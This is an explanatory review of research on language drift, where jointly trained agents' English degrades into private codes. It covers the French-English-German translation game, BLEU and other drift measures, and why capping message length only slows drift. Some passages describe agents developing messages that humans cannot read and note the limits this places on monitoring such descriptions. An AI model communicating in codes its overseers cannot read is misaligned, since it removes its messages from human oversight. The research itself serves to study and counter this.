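# Grounding and reference-based constraints against language drift in jointly trained agents

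## How jointly trained agents drift from human language, and how drift is measured

Language drift occurs when artificial agents' messages move away from the human language they were first trained on. It happens, for example, when two programs that already write passable English learn a task together by communicating in English. Their results on the task improve while their English gets worse. In bad cases, their messages become strings that no English speaker could follow but that the partner program still acts on correctly.

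The problem came out of research on emergent communication, in which agents begin with no language and develop a code because they need one to do the task. The codes work, but people cannot read them. One remedy was to teach the agents a human language first, but the effect did not last. When Mike Lewis and colleagues trained negotiating agents in 2017, first on human language and then on an external reward, the messages soon diverged from English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) followed up on that result with an experiment that measured the drift. Most of the defences tried then and since tie the messages to something human: the length of a human sentence, the statistics of human text, a picture, a stock of human-written examples, or a partner whose habits stay fixed.

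In the simplest case, there are two agents. A sender sees something that the receiver cannot see and writes a message about it, and the receiver acts on that message alone. Training has two stages. In the first, each agent learns separately from human-written text. By the end, the sender writes recognisable but imperfect English, and the receiver can use English about as well. In the second stage, joint training, the agents perform the task together repeatedly, and the training procedure adjusts both to raise a shared score that depends only on what the receiver did.

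### Why the task reward leaves the language unprotected

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) formalize the game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. The sender s turns an observation o into a message m = s(o), the receiver r turns the message into an action a = r(m), and both agents receive the reward R(o, a). The message affects the reward only through the action, so two messages that lead to the same action earn the same reward, even if one is a sentence and the other is noise.

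If the sender swaps the words "dog" and "table" and the receiver learns to swap them back, the agents' actions and rewards stay the same. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this for pairs of language models in which one describes another model's internal activity in English and its partner tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. Any consistent rewording that the partner undoes leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so even a high score cannot guarantee that a person reading the description literally would get the information the sender put in it. The argument does not seem to depend on anything specific to autoencoders, so it should hold for any pair trained only on the outcome. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, find the same problem in the training of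 current reasoning models, where a reward for the correct final answer does not constrain the text before it.

Even when the reward neither favors nor penalizes English, messages drift because the English at the start of joint training is never the best possible code for the task. The sender makes mistakes, and the receiver misreads some correct messages. Training reinforces any change of wording that makes the right action a little more likely, and few of the possible changes are improvements in English. The receiver is changing at the same time. If the sender happens to use a strange word for something a few times, the receiver learns what the word goes with. The strange word then brings as much reward as the proper one, since no outsider who would misunderstand it takes part in the game. Researchers call this mutual adjustment between sender and receiver co-adaptation.

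Economy probably contributes to drift as well. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that when training optimises the channel together with the task, it rewards agents for passing on only the distinctions their partners need, and much of English grammar carries distinctions a partner can do without.

Lu and colleagues observed co-adaptation in a toy setting called the Lewis game. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, and the researchers invented a language with exactly one word for each value. They pretrained the agents on only ten objects, so the sender began with about 65% of its words right. Joint training raised that figure, so the agents learned some of the language by playing. But accuracy on the task ended higher than accuracy in the language, so the receiver must have been rebuilding some objects correctly from messages with wrong words in them. The researchers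 also tracked the sender's choice of word for one property value over time. The correct word, number 22, was the most probable at first, but word 21 gradually replaced it.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) sorted drift into kinds using a game in which a sender describes one of two cartoon scenes and a receiver must pick out the one described.

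Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. Lu and colleagues give a mild example, in which an agent asks "is cat?" where it used to ask "is it a cat?". In a more severe case, a sender in the picture game produced "it is camping camping" and repeated the last word to the end of the message.

In semantic drift, words or whole messages stop meaning what they mean in the human language. Lee and colleagues found a sender that wrote "punk" for a child. It used "punk" in 15 of the 35 development-set captions whose human English version contains "child". No training text connected the two words, so the connection must have formed during joint training.

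Pragmatic drift is harder to spot because the message is fluent and true, but the agents read more into it than a person would. In one experiment with the picture game, the sender could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so its messages were grammatical and accurate. In one round it sent "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only have guessed which picture was meant, but the receiver chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suppose that the pair had settled on some extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or perhaps something about pixel intensity that a person would never think of.

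Researchers don't all classify drift the same way. Instead of pragmatic drift, Lu and colleagues list "functional drift", in which an agent's actions don't match its words, as when it agrees on one trade and carries out another. A single message can also show more than one kind of drift. One of Lee's senders had to describe an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, and wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", followed by more repetitions of "table". The sender used "teaching" in place of "man", and the message is ungrammatical. The receiver still produced a fluent German sentence about an older man looking at a table, and its only error was to call the jacket a shirt.

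### Where the evidence comes from

Large modern models also drift. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters to play a version of Among Us, a game in which crewmates have to talk to work out which player is the killer. A penalty in the training objective kept the models' language close to the original model's. When the penalty was too low, all the models trained by reinforcement learning abandoned natural language within a few iterations and filled the discussions with random tokens. Their play also stopped improving, so this looks more like collapse than the development of a private code.

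When Sarkar and colleagues let all the crewmates learn at once, the crewmates developed something closer to a private code. Sometimes they printed blank lines on their turns, which left the killer as the only speaker, and then voted the speaker out. In a similar trick, they stood still and voted out whoever moved. Together, these conventions gave nearly perfect win rates in the first round of training, but they depend on every crewmate knowing them, and a newcomer would not.

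A second case is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at the company Anthropic built the kind of describing and rebuilding pairs that Denamganaï's proof concerns. They note that nothing in the reconstruction objective keeps the descriptions readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. Later runs began with training on written summaries and added a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The garbling did not return, though they think enough optimisation would probably bring it back eventually.

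Readable text can also contain a private convention. Denamganaï tested two of the released pairs by giving each sender's descriptions to a receiver from a different pair. For the pair built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, the new receiver did as well as the original one. For the pair built on Gemma-3-12B, the original receiver benefited more from the descriptions than the new one did, on at least some of the tests.

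In these cases, nobody has a human-written version of what a crewmate should have said at a given moment, or the correct English for a pattern of activity inside a model, so it is hard to say how far the messages have moved or in what respect. Controlled measurement began in 2019 and 2020 with much smaller models. The agents in Lee's and Lu's studies were recurrent networks with a single layer of 256 hidden units, and they played a game that Lee and colleagues designed for the purpose.

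### The translation game

The task is to translate French into German by way of English. The sender translates French into English, and the receiver translates that English into German. Each first learns its own language pair from IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks. After this stage, the sender produces ordinary machine-translated English.

Joint training then uses different material, a dataset called Multi30k, which holds about 30,000 photographs with a caption for each in English, French and German. A round goes like this. The sender reads the French caption and writes an English message. The receiver reads that message and assigns a probability to every possible German sentence. The training procedure looks up the probability that the receiver gave to the human-written German caption, and the logarithm of that probability is the sender's reward:

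R = log p(correct German | English message)

The receiver learns from the same quantity, through supervised training on the message and the correct German translation. Lee and colleagues used the English caption only for evaluation.

The translation game suits the study of drift because every French caption has a human reference, an English sentence that a person wrote for the same picture. Researchers can use it to check whether an agent's message is good English and has the right content. The agents never train on these references during the game, so they cannot have learned to match them. Negotiation and dialogue have no such reference, which makes it hard to tell a strange message from an unusual but sensible one. The translation task also does not require English. Lee and colleagues trained a translator of the same design directly from French to German, and it outscored every pair of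 agents that had to go through English.

One technical obstacle deserves a word, since the experiments differ in how they get round it. Neural networks learn by following gradients, that is, by working out how a small change in each parameter would change the score. A message consists of whole words, and the choice of a word jumps from one option to another with nothing in between, so no gradient passes from the receiver back to the sender. Lee and colleagues used a policy gradient method called REINFORCE: the sender samples a message, and the procedure raises the probability of its words if the reward beat expectations and lowers it if the reward fell short. Lu and colleagues used the Gumbel straight-through estimator. At each position it adds random noise g to the log-probabilities of the possible next words and computes

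y = softmax((log p + g) / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how far the scores spread out over the vocabulary. The sender sends the single word with the highest value in y. When the time comes to compute gradients, the procedure pretends that the smooth vector y itself went through the channel, so that the receiver's error can flow back into the sender. This is an approximation, but a less noisy one than sampling and rewarding. Both methods push the sender towards whatever helps the German, and drift appears under both.

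### Scores for the task and for the language

The standard metric in translation is BLEU, which measures how many of a text's short word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in a human reference, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The task score is the BLEU of the final German against the human German caption, and the language score is the BLEU of the intermediate English against the human English caption.

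BLEU is a crude measure that penalizes even good paraphrases. Against the reference "a child sitting on a rock formation", for example, the message "a kid perched on some boulders" would score close to zero. The absolute language score is therefore not very informative, and Lee and colleagues measure drift by the change from the pretrained sender's score. BLEU also doesn't show whether a score fell because of broken grammar, wrong words, or excessive length. Lu and colleagues added two measures to distinguish these faults.

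The first measure is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is how improbable the agents' English is under a separate language model trained on human text. A higher NLL means the English is less like human text. Lu and colleagues trained their language model on photograph captions and used NLL to track structural drift. NLL does not measure whether the English conveys the intended content. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the intended message is about two elephants and a lion, but a sentence about democracy being a political system still counts as good English.

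Image retrieval accuracy, or R1, measures semantic drift. A separately trained ranking model uses the English message to pick the matching photograph out of 20, so random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The ranker is not very accurate even with the pretrained sender's English, and because it was trained on human captions, broken grammar may well cause errors even when the content words are right. R1 is therefore a rough measure of meaning, useful mainly for comparing runs.

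Lazaridou and colleagues similarly used two language models in the picture game, one that scores a message by itself and another that scores it given the picture. None of these measures can detect pragmatic drift, since "Mike has a hat" is good English and true of the picture. To detect it, they had people take the receiver's place and compared their success with that of the receiver trained alongside the sender. When a sender and receiver had built their code from scratch, the receiver was right 98% of the time on the harder pictures, while people did no better than chance. Because people can also adapt to a sender, they mixed messages from several models in each session so that annotators would not learn any one model's patterns.

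Neither Lee nor Lu had people translate the drifted English into German. They measured structural and semantic drift but mostly did not measure pragmatic drift in the translation game.

### A run with no constraint

Lu and colleagues trained one set of agents with only the Gumbel estimator, using no reward for good English, no further human examples, and no length limit beyond a technical maximum of 40 tokens.

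| Measure | After pretraining | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| German BLEU (task score) | 15.68 | 27.11 |
| English BLEU (language score) | 29.39 | 14.5 |
| NLL of the English | 2.49 | 5.33 |
| Image retrieval accuracy (R1) | 21.9% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the table in the paper's appendix and are averages over five runs, taken at the point in training where the German was best. The paper's main text gives the fall in English BLEU as 10.2 points, but the table, which is the fuller record, gives 14.9.

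The pair became far better at producing German, but the language score halved. If the NLL figures are per-token averages in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, a typical token of the English became about seventeen times less probable as human text. Retrieval accuracy fell most of the way to chance.

The drift is also visible in the messages. For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the sender wrote "a man doing it of on a black barbecue" followed by a row of full stops. For rare words, it joined fragments into new words such as "acacgame". Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English sentences from different systems. The participants preferred the pretrained sender's English to the drifted English in 75% of comparisons when they could see the French original, and in 84% when they could not. These human judgements agree in direction with the automatic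 scores.

Lee and colleagues found that a drifted sender's vocabulary across the Multi30k development set grew from 2,867 distinct tokens to 3,197, while the average number of distinct tokens per sentence fell from 12.0 to 9.2. The sender repeated words more within each message. It also used the most common English words much less than people do, possibly because those words help the receiver least in telling captions apart.

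In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the English stable with their own countermeasure, then switched it off after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with plain joint training. Each time, the language score began to drop steeply as soon as the countermeasure ended, while the task score kept improving, so an unlucky starting point does not explain the drift.

Some of the drop in BLEU in the unconstrained run comes from padding. The reward gives the sender no reason to end a message, so it adds surplus full stops, which lower BLEU even when the words before them are sound. Lee and colleagues had seen the same problem a year earlier and cut messages off at the length of the French sentence. Even so, in their run without any other constraint, English BLEU fell from 27.18 to 12.38 while German BLEU rose from 16.30 to 24.51.

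## Capping message length at the length of a human sentence

An obvious remedy for the surplus full stops is to limit how much the sender can write. Lee and colleagues capped messages at the length of the French sentence throughout their study, including in runs where they added other constraints.

### What the cap requires

The sender still writes one token at a time, and it can end the message at any point by producing an end-of-sentence symbol. If it has not done so by the time the message has as many tokens as the French caption, the procedure cuts the message off and the receiver works with whatever is there. For a message m and a French caption f, the rule is

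length(m) ≤ length(f)

The cap limits only the length of a message, not which tokens the sender uses, so the message need not be in English. Sullivan and Koller proved that a reward for the outcome alone permits unlimited drift, and their proof holds for any maximum length, even a single token. A cap could still change what training usually does, because the proof only concerns what training allows.

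French is an odd yardstick for English, but a practical one, since the sender never sees the human English caption. The fit is loose. Counting words and punctuation marks, the French for "a child sitting on a rock formation." has seven tokens and the English has eight, so a sender that reproduced the human caption perfectly would lose its full stop. Another French caption, about a toddler eating a snack, has sixteen tokens where the English has eleven, which leaves room for five tokens of padding. (The agents split rare words into fragments and count the fragments, so the real limits differ a little from these.)

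Lu and colleagues later ran their own agents with and without such a cap. The cap was probably the length of the French caption, because their text describes it that way and their results table has the same tick beside their capped runs and Lee's. The tick's column is labelled "ref len", for reference length, which would normally mean the length of the human English sentence, but the two lengths are usually close in this game.

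The technical maximum of 40 tokens in Lu's uncapped runs hardly constrains the language. Human captions in Multi30k average about 13 tokens by Lee's token counts, so a sender could write a complete caption of that length and still add about 27 full stops.

A cap treats two equally successful messages the same as long as both fit, whereas a penalty on every word favours the shorter one, however short both already are. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used such a penalty to train a sender that describes one image out of four over repeated rounds. For each target, the sender drafted four descriptions, and training favoured the shortest one the receiver understood over any that were longer or had failed. In games with people, using photographs, the messages shrank by 41% over a game while the players' accuracy rose.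 The messages grew 7% longer when the researchers rewarded only success, and were short but communicated less well when they rewarded only brevity.

*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) tests both a maximum message length and a penalty on length, using agents that invent a code from scratch. With only a maximum of 30 symbols, the agents communicated successfully but their code was inefficient. Adding a moderate length penalty brought the code close to the best possible one, but when the penalty was too high, the agents could not settle on a code that worked.

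A length penalty can encourage language drift because it rewards the sender for leaving out words such as "is" and "a", which the receiver can often do without. A cap does not reward shortening a message that already fits.

### Why Lee and colleagues introduced it

Only the sender continues past the end of its sentence. The receiver learns where to stop from human German captions. Lee and colleagues found that without a length limit, their sender tended to send the same token repeatedly.

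They granted that redundancy might be good for communication. Their objection was that it spoiled the measurement by lowering BLEU.

The reason lies in how BLEU works. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, the 2002 paper that introduced the score, compute the share of matching word sequences, or precision, separately for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, giving p₁ to p₄. Repetition doesn't help, since a word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. The word "the" written seven times, for example, gets 2/7 against a reference that contains it twice. The score is then

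BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a brevity penalty. For a text of c tokens and a reference of r tokens, it equals e^(1 − r/c) if the text is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. The formula has no separate penalty for long texts because Papineni and colleagues judged that precision already takes care of them. Every surplus token makes the denominators larger and adds nothing to the matches.

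The reference "a man is sitting on a bench ." has eight tokens, counting the full stop. One hypothetical sender writes exactly this sentence and adds eight more full stops. A second adds no padding but writes "punk" instead of "man", drifting as Lee's sender did with "child". A third adds the padding and also writes "punk".

| Message | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
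| Correct sentence, eight extra full stops | 8/16 | 7/15 | 6/14 | 5/13 | 44.3 |
| "punk" for "man", no padding | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 70.7 |
| "punk" for "man", eight extra full stops | 7/16 | 5/15 | 4/14 | 3/13 | 31.3 |

A person would immediately understand the padded sentence and would be misled by the one about a punk, yet the padded sentence scores much lower. The French "un homme est assis sur un banc ." also has eight tokens, so the cap cuts each message after the eighth. The first message then matches the reference and scores 100, and the third rises from 31.3 to 70.7. The second was never too long, so it stays at 70.7 and would still mislead a reader into believing there is a punk on the bench.

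(Published BLEU scores pool the counts from a whole test set before dividing, so scores for single sentences are only an illustration. The arithmetic works the same way.)

The cap therefore served partly to make BLEU a better measure of drift. Lee and colleagues argued that once the length is fixed, a fall in BLEU must mean that the language has drifted further. That claim is a little too strong, since a good paraphrase also lowers BLEU, but the cap does remove excess length, a large and fairly harmless cause of low scores.

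Both faults appear in the messages of Lu's uncapped sender. For "a young girl is swimming in a pool", it wrote "a young girl swimming in a pool" followed by a row of full stops. Without the full stops, this is a good caption. For a smiling man in a green jacket, it wrote "a man jacket green smiles" and another row of full stops, but this message is still ungrammatical without them. For skiers in front of a lodge, it wrote "the ththare ahead the thth", which no amount of shortening would fix.

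### The same agents with and without a cap

Lu and colleagues trained both versions with the Gumbel estimator, using five random seeds for each. The last column of the table below compares the two losses. In English BLEU, for instance, the uncapped agents lost 14.9 points and the capped agents lost 6.0, so the cap prevented about 60% of the loss.

| Measure | Pretrained | Joint training, no cap | Joint training, capped | Share of the loss prevented |
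|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BLEU (language score) | 29.39 | 14.5 | 23.41 | about 60% |
| NLL of the English | 2.49 | 5.33 | 5.04 | about 10% |
| Image retrieval accuracy (R1) | 21.9% | 9.7% | 18.9% | about 75% |
| German BLEU (task score) | 15.68 | 27.11 | 26.94 | no loss |

The cap barely lowered task performance. The German scores differed by 0.17 points, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.14 for the uncapped agents and 0.20 for the capped ones. If the long tails of full stops had carried information, or helped the receiver through redundancy, removing them should have lowered the scores more.

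The 8.9-point gain in English BLEU is large compared with the variation between runs, but it's hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues applied the limit in testing as well as in training. Some of the gain must come from trimming alone, as in the worked example, and would appear even if the sender had learned exactly the same language with or without the limit. Trimming the uncapped sender's messages only when scoring them would show how much of the gap closes.

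A long tail of full stops could easily lower the image retrieval score too, even though the ranking model does not count matching word sequences. The ranker is a recurrent network that reads the whole message in order, so the full stops come last, and it was trained on human captions, which end where they should. The recovery to 18.9% shows that the capped messages contain enough of the right words to pick out the photograph nearly as often as the pretrained sender's did, but it doesn't show that the cap made the sender choose better words.

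NLL was only 0.29 lower with the cap, which may be chance, since the standard deviation of the uncapped runs was 0.39. If the figures are read as before, a typical token of the capped English was still about thirteen times less probable than one from the pretrained sender, compared with seventeen times for the uncapped English. The averages may hide some improvement, because the padding would lower the uncapped score if the language model finds a long run of full stops easy to predict. Even so, the capped score of 5.04 is far from the pretrained sender's 2.49. The capped sender's English was the right length and more of its words matched, but it was about as unlike a human caption as before.

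Lu and colleagues conclude that the cap "only slows down" drift, but elsewhere in the paper they write that it "caps" the drift. The table can't show which description is better, because it records each run only at the moment when its German was best.

### A capped run that still drifted badly

Lee's own results are much less favourable to the cap. With the cap as the only constraint, their sender lost an average of 14.8 points of English BLEU over three runs, nearly the same as Lu's agents lost without a cap.

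Excessive length cannot explain this fall. Lee's token counts imply that the drifted messages averaged about 14 tokens on the Multi30k development set, roughly the same as the pretrained sender's messages and about one more than the human captions. But the drifted messages were more repetitive. About 35% of their tokens repeated an earlier token in the same message, compared with 13% before joint training and 9% in the human captions.

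The message about the old man in the black jacket shows how padding can survive a cap. Its content, "A old teaching black watching on the table", takes eight tokens. The French caption allows about a dozen, and the sender filled the rest with "table table table". It had room for this padding because it left out words that a person would have needed.

In another case, the cap did not limit the message. The French caption about the toddler allowed at least sixteen tokens, but the sender used nine: "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The receiver turned this into a German sentence about a child who sits at a table and reads a book. The child and the table are correct, although neither word is in the message, but the book should have been a snack.

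Lee's sender also produced too few full stops, the opposite of the problem with Lu's uncapped sender. In a test on the TED-talk data, Lee's sender produced a full stop in only a little over a third of the cases where the human English had one. The cap may be partly responsible, since a message cut off in the middle never reaches its full stop.

The two capped runs differ in too many ways to show that a cap works with the Gumbel estimator and fails with REINFORCE. Lee and colleagues added a bonus for varied output to encourage exploration, and their initial learning rate was a hundred times higher than Lu's. The two teams also split words into fragments differently, and their pretrained senders started from different scores. Most importantly, Lee and colleagues give no scores for an uncapped run, so their paper does not show how much worse the English would have been without the cap.

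A later replication suggests how much such details can matter. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) again trained small recurrent agents on the translation game, using plain REINFORCE. Their sender's English BLEU fell only from 32.6 to 30.0, while the German BLEU rose from 18.0 to 30.3. They found a few differences from the earlier code. They compared each reward with a moving average of past rewards, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained a separate network to predict the reward. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they did not limit the size of individual updates. They also tokenized the captions before lowercasing them, whereas the earlier teams lowercased first, and they used a standard BLEU program that scores ordinary text instead of tokens.

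Noukhovitch and colleagues think the likelier explanation is when each team stopped training. They argue that in the earlier studies, the German score levelled off while training continued, and the extra steps added drift without improving the task. They chose their own settings so that the scores would level off near the end of the run. This probably isn't the full explanation either, because English BLEU fell from 36.2 to 29.6 when they replaced the recurrent agents with transformers, now the standard type of network.

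Lee's run and the recurrent replication used nominally the same training method, but their losses differ by about 12 points, more than the 8.9 points between Lu's capped and uncapped agents. The main evidence for the cap is therefore Lu's experiment, where both sets of agents came from the same pretrained models and used the same estimator.

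## Why a length limit slows drift without stopping it

In both studies, the senders with a length limit still drifted. A stricter limit would not have prevented this, because for any English message, a vast number of other messages have the same length and could earn the same reward.

### The relabelling argument

Start with a sender s and a receiver r that do the task well in English. Let π be a relabelling of the vocabulary, meaning a rule that gives every word a replacement and never uses the same replacement twice. The sender now replaces each word it would have written according to π, and the receiver reverses the replacement before it reads. For every observation o,

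r(π⁻¹(π(s(o)))) = r(s(o))

Swapping "dog" and "table" is a relabelling that changes only two words. The receiver takes the same action as before, so the reward is the same.

A relabelling replaces words one for one and must leave the end-of-sentence symbol unchanged, because that symbol determines the length. The new message is therefore exactly as long as the old one. If the English message fits under a limit, the relabelled message does too, so no length limit, however tight, can favor English over any of its relabellings.

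A length limit doesn't constrain word order either. A message of twelve different words has 12!, or about 479 million, possible orders, all of the same length, and a receiver can learn to undo any fixed reordering. Some of the drifted English seems to have been reordered like this. One of Lee's senders wrote "a player football american", which follows the French "joueur de football américain", and Lu's uncapped sender wrote "a group of officers scottish". Keeping the French order doesn't make the message longer, and the receiver can still get the German right.

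Even the Lewis game, a toy setting with a vocabulary of 25 words, allows 25! relabellings (about 1.6 × 10²⁵), and only one of them is the language the researchers invented. A relabelling picked at random would keep the proper meaning of one word in 25 on average, for a language score of about 4%. When Lu and colleagues started agents from random weights instead of pretrained ones, the language score ended close to zero, although those agents were only slightly worse at the task.

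More than 25! codes work, because the receiver can read the same word differently in different positions. If each of the five positions carries one property, each position needs only five different words out of the 25. That gives (25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21)⁵, or about 10³⁴, workable codes. The agents that started from random weights did use the same word for several property values.

In the translation game, Lee's agents had a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, which allows 20,000¹², or about 4 × 10⁵¹, possible twelve-token messages. Multi30k has only some 30,000 captions. Two tokens allow 400 million combinations, enough to give every caption its own message. Such a code would be useless for captions the agents had never seen, but it gives an idea of how much room a twelve-token limit leaves.

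Like Sullivan and Koller's proof, the relabelling argument shows that the reward permits agents to leave English, not that they will. If a sender starts using "table" to mean a dog, the receiver will misread it until it learns the new meaning, and the pair will lose reward in the meantime. A pair that began with perfect English might therefore keep using it.

Something like this happened in the Lewis game. The agents drifted after pretraining on ten objects, but when Lu and colleagues pretrained them on more than ten, they solved the whole game in the invented language, which left no drift to study. Every message had five words in both cases, but the agents pretrained on more objects started with fewer mistakes.

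### What the cap does prevent

A sender can depart from English by adding words as well as by changing them, and the cap does help limit additions. Lu's uncapped sender had about 27 positions free after a caption of normal length. With just two symbols, it could use those positions to send 2²⁷, or about 134 million, different signals. In principle, an uncapped sender could write a perfect English caption and put the real message after it.

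The sender in the experiment mostly wrote full stops rather than anything so elaborate, and the German was hardly worse when the cap removed them. But a cap rules out both behaviors, as long as it leaves little room after a normal caption.

A cap also limits space, so a repeated word may take the place of one the receiver needs. Repetition can then lower the pair's reward, which it rarely does when there is room for 40 tokens. In Lee's runs, this loss was too small to stop the repetition. For the child on the rock formation, one sender wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". Two of the eight words are repeats, and the message seems to break off before mentioning the rock.

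This would explain why the cap in Lu's experiment recovered much of the English BLEU but hardly improved the NLL. The cap removed the surplus tokens but did not constrain which words the agents used in the remaining space or how they ordered them.

### Drift when the length cannot change

The Lewis game is the cleanest test of the argument because its messages are fixed at five words. Even so, word 21 replaced word 22, the correct word for one property value.

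In the invented language, words 21 to 25 all belong to the fifth property, so word 21 was already the proper word for a neighboring value. If the sender used it for both values, the receiver could no longer tell them apart by that word, and the agents would lose reward. If the sender also found a new word for the neighboring value, they would lose no reward, as expected from the argument. Lu and colleagues plotted the sender's choices for only one of the two values, so either could have happened.

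This is a small case, and the sender's words became more accurate on average during joint training. Lu and colleagues provide better evidence. When they raised the temperature τ of the Gumbel estimator from 1 to 10, the agents with no countermeasure ended with lower language scores, though every message still had five words. These agents still handled all 30 objects used in joint training perfectly, so the reward did not reflect the damage to the language. They also did worse on objects they had not seen, which suggests that part of the loss was poor learning and not a well-made private code.

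In the translation game, the receiver translated the message about a punk on "a broken" as "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen", a child sitting on a rock. This matches the human German caption word for word, so no other message could have produced a better translation. Someone reading the English message would picture a punk and not know about the rock.

The word "punk" is no longer than "child", so a length limit cannot discourage the substitution. The sender substituted it inconsistently, using "punk" in only 15 of the 35 development captions about a child and also using it for a toddler. This does not undermine the argument, which requires only that some non-English messages fit under the limit and receive as much reward as the English ones. But the count comes from a single trained model, and Lee and colleagues report only "some instances" of such reassignment, so it is weak evidence of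 how often agents trained under a length limit will give a word a new meaning.

### Whether the drift eventually stops

The argument doesn't establish how far a capped sender will drift. It might keep drifting slowly, or it might drift for a while and then stabilize, with better English than it would have had without a cap. The second possibility matches the caption to Lu's learning curves, which describes the cap as limiting drift, not just slowing it.

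Lu reports that the BLEU, NLL and image retrieval scores of the English all diverge without the length cap, and that the cap limits the drift in each. The curves show each score, averaged over five runs, against the number of joint training steps.

If the capped curves do flatten, that would show that the average scores had stopped getting worse by the end of these runs, but the language could still be changing. BLEU treats all wrong words the same, so a sender that has replaced "child" with "punk" can later replace "punk" with "airline" without any effect on the score.

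A flat curve also would not prove that the cap was responsible. Once a pair gets nearly everything right, as the Lewis agents did on their training objects, there is little reward left to gain, so the sender has little pressure to change. A falling learning rate can also flatten the curve. Lee and colleagues reduced theirs during training, so the agents changed less with each step. Lu and colleagues kept theirs constant in the translation game, which makes a flat stretch in their curves more informative.

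The spread of the results suggests that the capped runs had settled at a stable level. Their NLL had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the uncapped runs, and runs that were still drifting would probably be more scattered. But the level they reached was hardly better than that of the uncapped runs. If the cap did stop the loss of fluency, it did so after nearly all of the loss had occurred.

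The cap also doesn't determine where such a level would lie. Lee's capped sender ended about 11 points of English BLEU below Lu's, and a sender that relabelled every word would score zero even if its messages were exactly the right length, so "slows" is the safer description. A firmer answer would need capped runs that continue long after the German has levelled off, with a record of individual words like the one for word 22.

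### When shorter messages earn more

A penalty on every word breaks the tie between English and other codes by favoring any code that conveys the same meaning in fewer words than English. A cap set far below human length has much the same effect, because the English sentence no longer fits. Either could cause the kind of drift that a cap at human length is meant to slow.

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested language models under this kind of pressure. In its main scenario, an alien called a Veyru has fallen ill. A stranger at the scene can observe the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and a doctor who knows the medicine must rely on the stranger's reports. The patient deteriorates if the two take too long to communicate, as the project's leaders explain in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026).

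The agents developed languages that people could not understand. The messages had a regular structure, in which meaningful parts combined to make larger meanings, and the agents could form new words from existing pieces. They adapted in conversation, without updates to their weights.

Time pressure was necessary for this result but not sufficient. The agents also had to run on strong models and have a "postmortem" stage in which they could agree on conventions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that once a language existed, new agents could learn it just from seeing it in use, and weaker models could learn a language they could not have started. Adding agents that have so far used only English may therefore do little to restore English.

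A length penalty can also produce messages that people understand well. Vaduguru and colleagues built a sender for picture-description games. They first trained its weights on simulated games with a model receiver, then kept the weights fixed while it played with people. During these games, the sender used earlier turns to shorten its descriptions. With photographs, people's success rose by 16% over a game as the messages got shorter. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no obvious names, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this sender than to one trained for success alone.

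The sender mostly dropped function words such as articles and prepositions. It also dropped details that had turned out not to matter. In one game, it stopped mentioning kites when describing a photograph because the kites did not distinguish that photograph from another on the screen. Earlier studies that Vaduguru and colleagues cite found that human partners also shorten their descriptions when they play repeatedly, and that each pair settles on its own meanings, which diverge from those of other pairs.

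The messages may have stayed readable partly because the model receiver had learned from human captions and did not change while the sender was training, so the sender could not teach it a new meaning for "punk". The requirement of success also mattered, since a model receiver's accuracy fell to near chance without it.

The people in these games had seen every earlier description, and the game showed them the right picture after each guess. Someone who joined for the last round would see only a short phrase whose meaning depended partly on earlier rounds. Success with a partner is therefore a weaker test of readability than success with a newcomer.

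Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, produced unreadable text by prompting alone, without training any weights or giving agents time to adapt to each other. Their prompt asked models to compress documents, didn't require the result to be readable by people, and encouraged mixing languages and scripts and replacing phrases with symbols, emoji and logical operators. In their headline result, the compressed text, which they call BabelTele, was 27.9% of the original length and kept 99.5% of the meaning by their measure.

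A model of ordinary text assigns BabelTele a very low probability. Its perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token, was 176.60 under Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.63 for the original documents, so a typical token was about 18 times less probable. University students answered fewer questions correctly when they read BabelTele instead of the original text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate.

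Ordinary summaries are also short, but their perplexity under the same model was 11.32, only a little above the original's. The documents therefore seem to have become unreadable because the prompt allowed it, not simply because they became shorter.

When the compression was mild, the unreadable BabelTele version had little advantage over summaries. On LoCoMo, a test of agents' memory for long conversations, the model was right 62.53% of the time with BabelTele and 61.05% with summaries, using nearly the same number of tokens. Under stronger compression, the summaries lost accuracy faster. If the same holds for agents in joint training, they would gain much more from a private code under a cap far below human length than under a cap at human length.

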